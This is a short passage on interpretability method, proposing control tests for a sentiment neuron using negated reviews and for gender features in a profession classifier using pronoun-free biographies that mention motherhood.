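The same controls would help with the older results. Reviews that call a film "not bad" or "hardly a masterpiece" would show whether a sentiment neuron combines meanings or tallies positive and negative words. To test the profession classifier, a researcher could remove "she" and "her" from a biography and add that the person is a mother of two. If the gender features still responded, and removing those features still changed the classifier's answer, they would be detecting more than pronouns.
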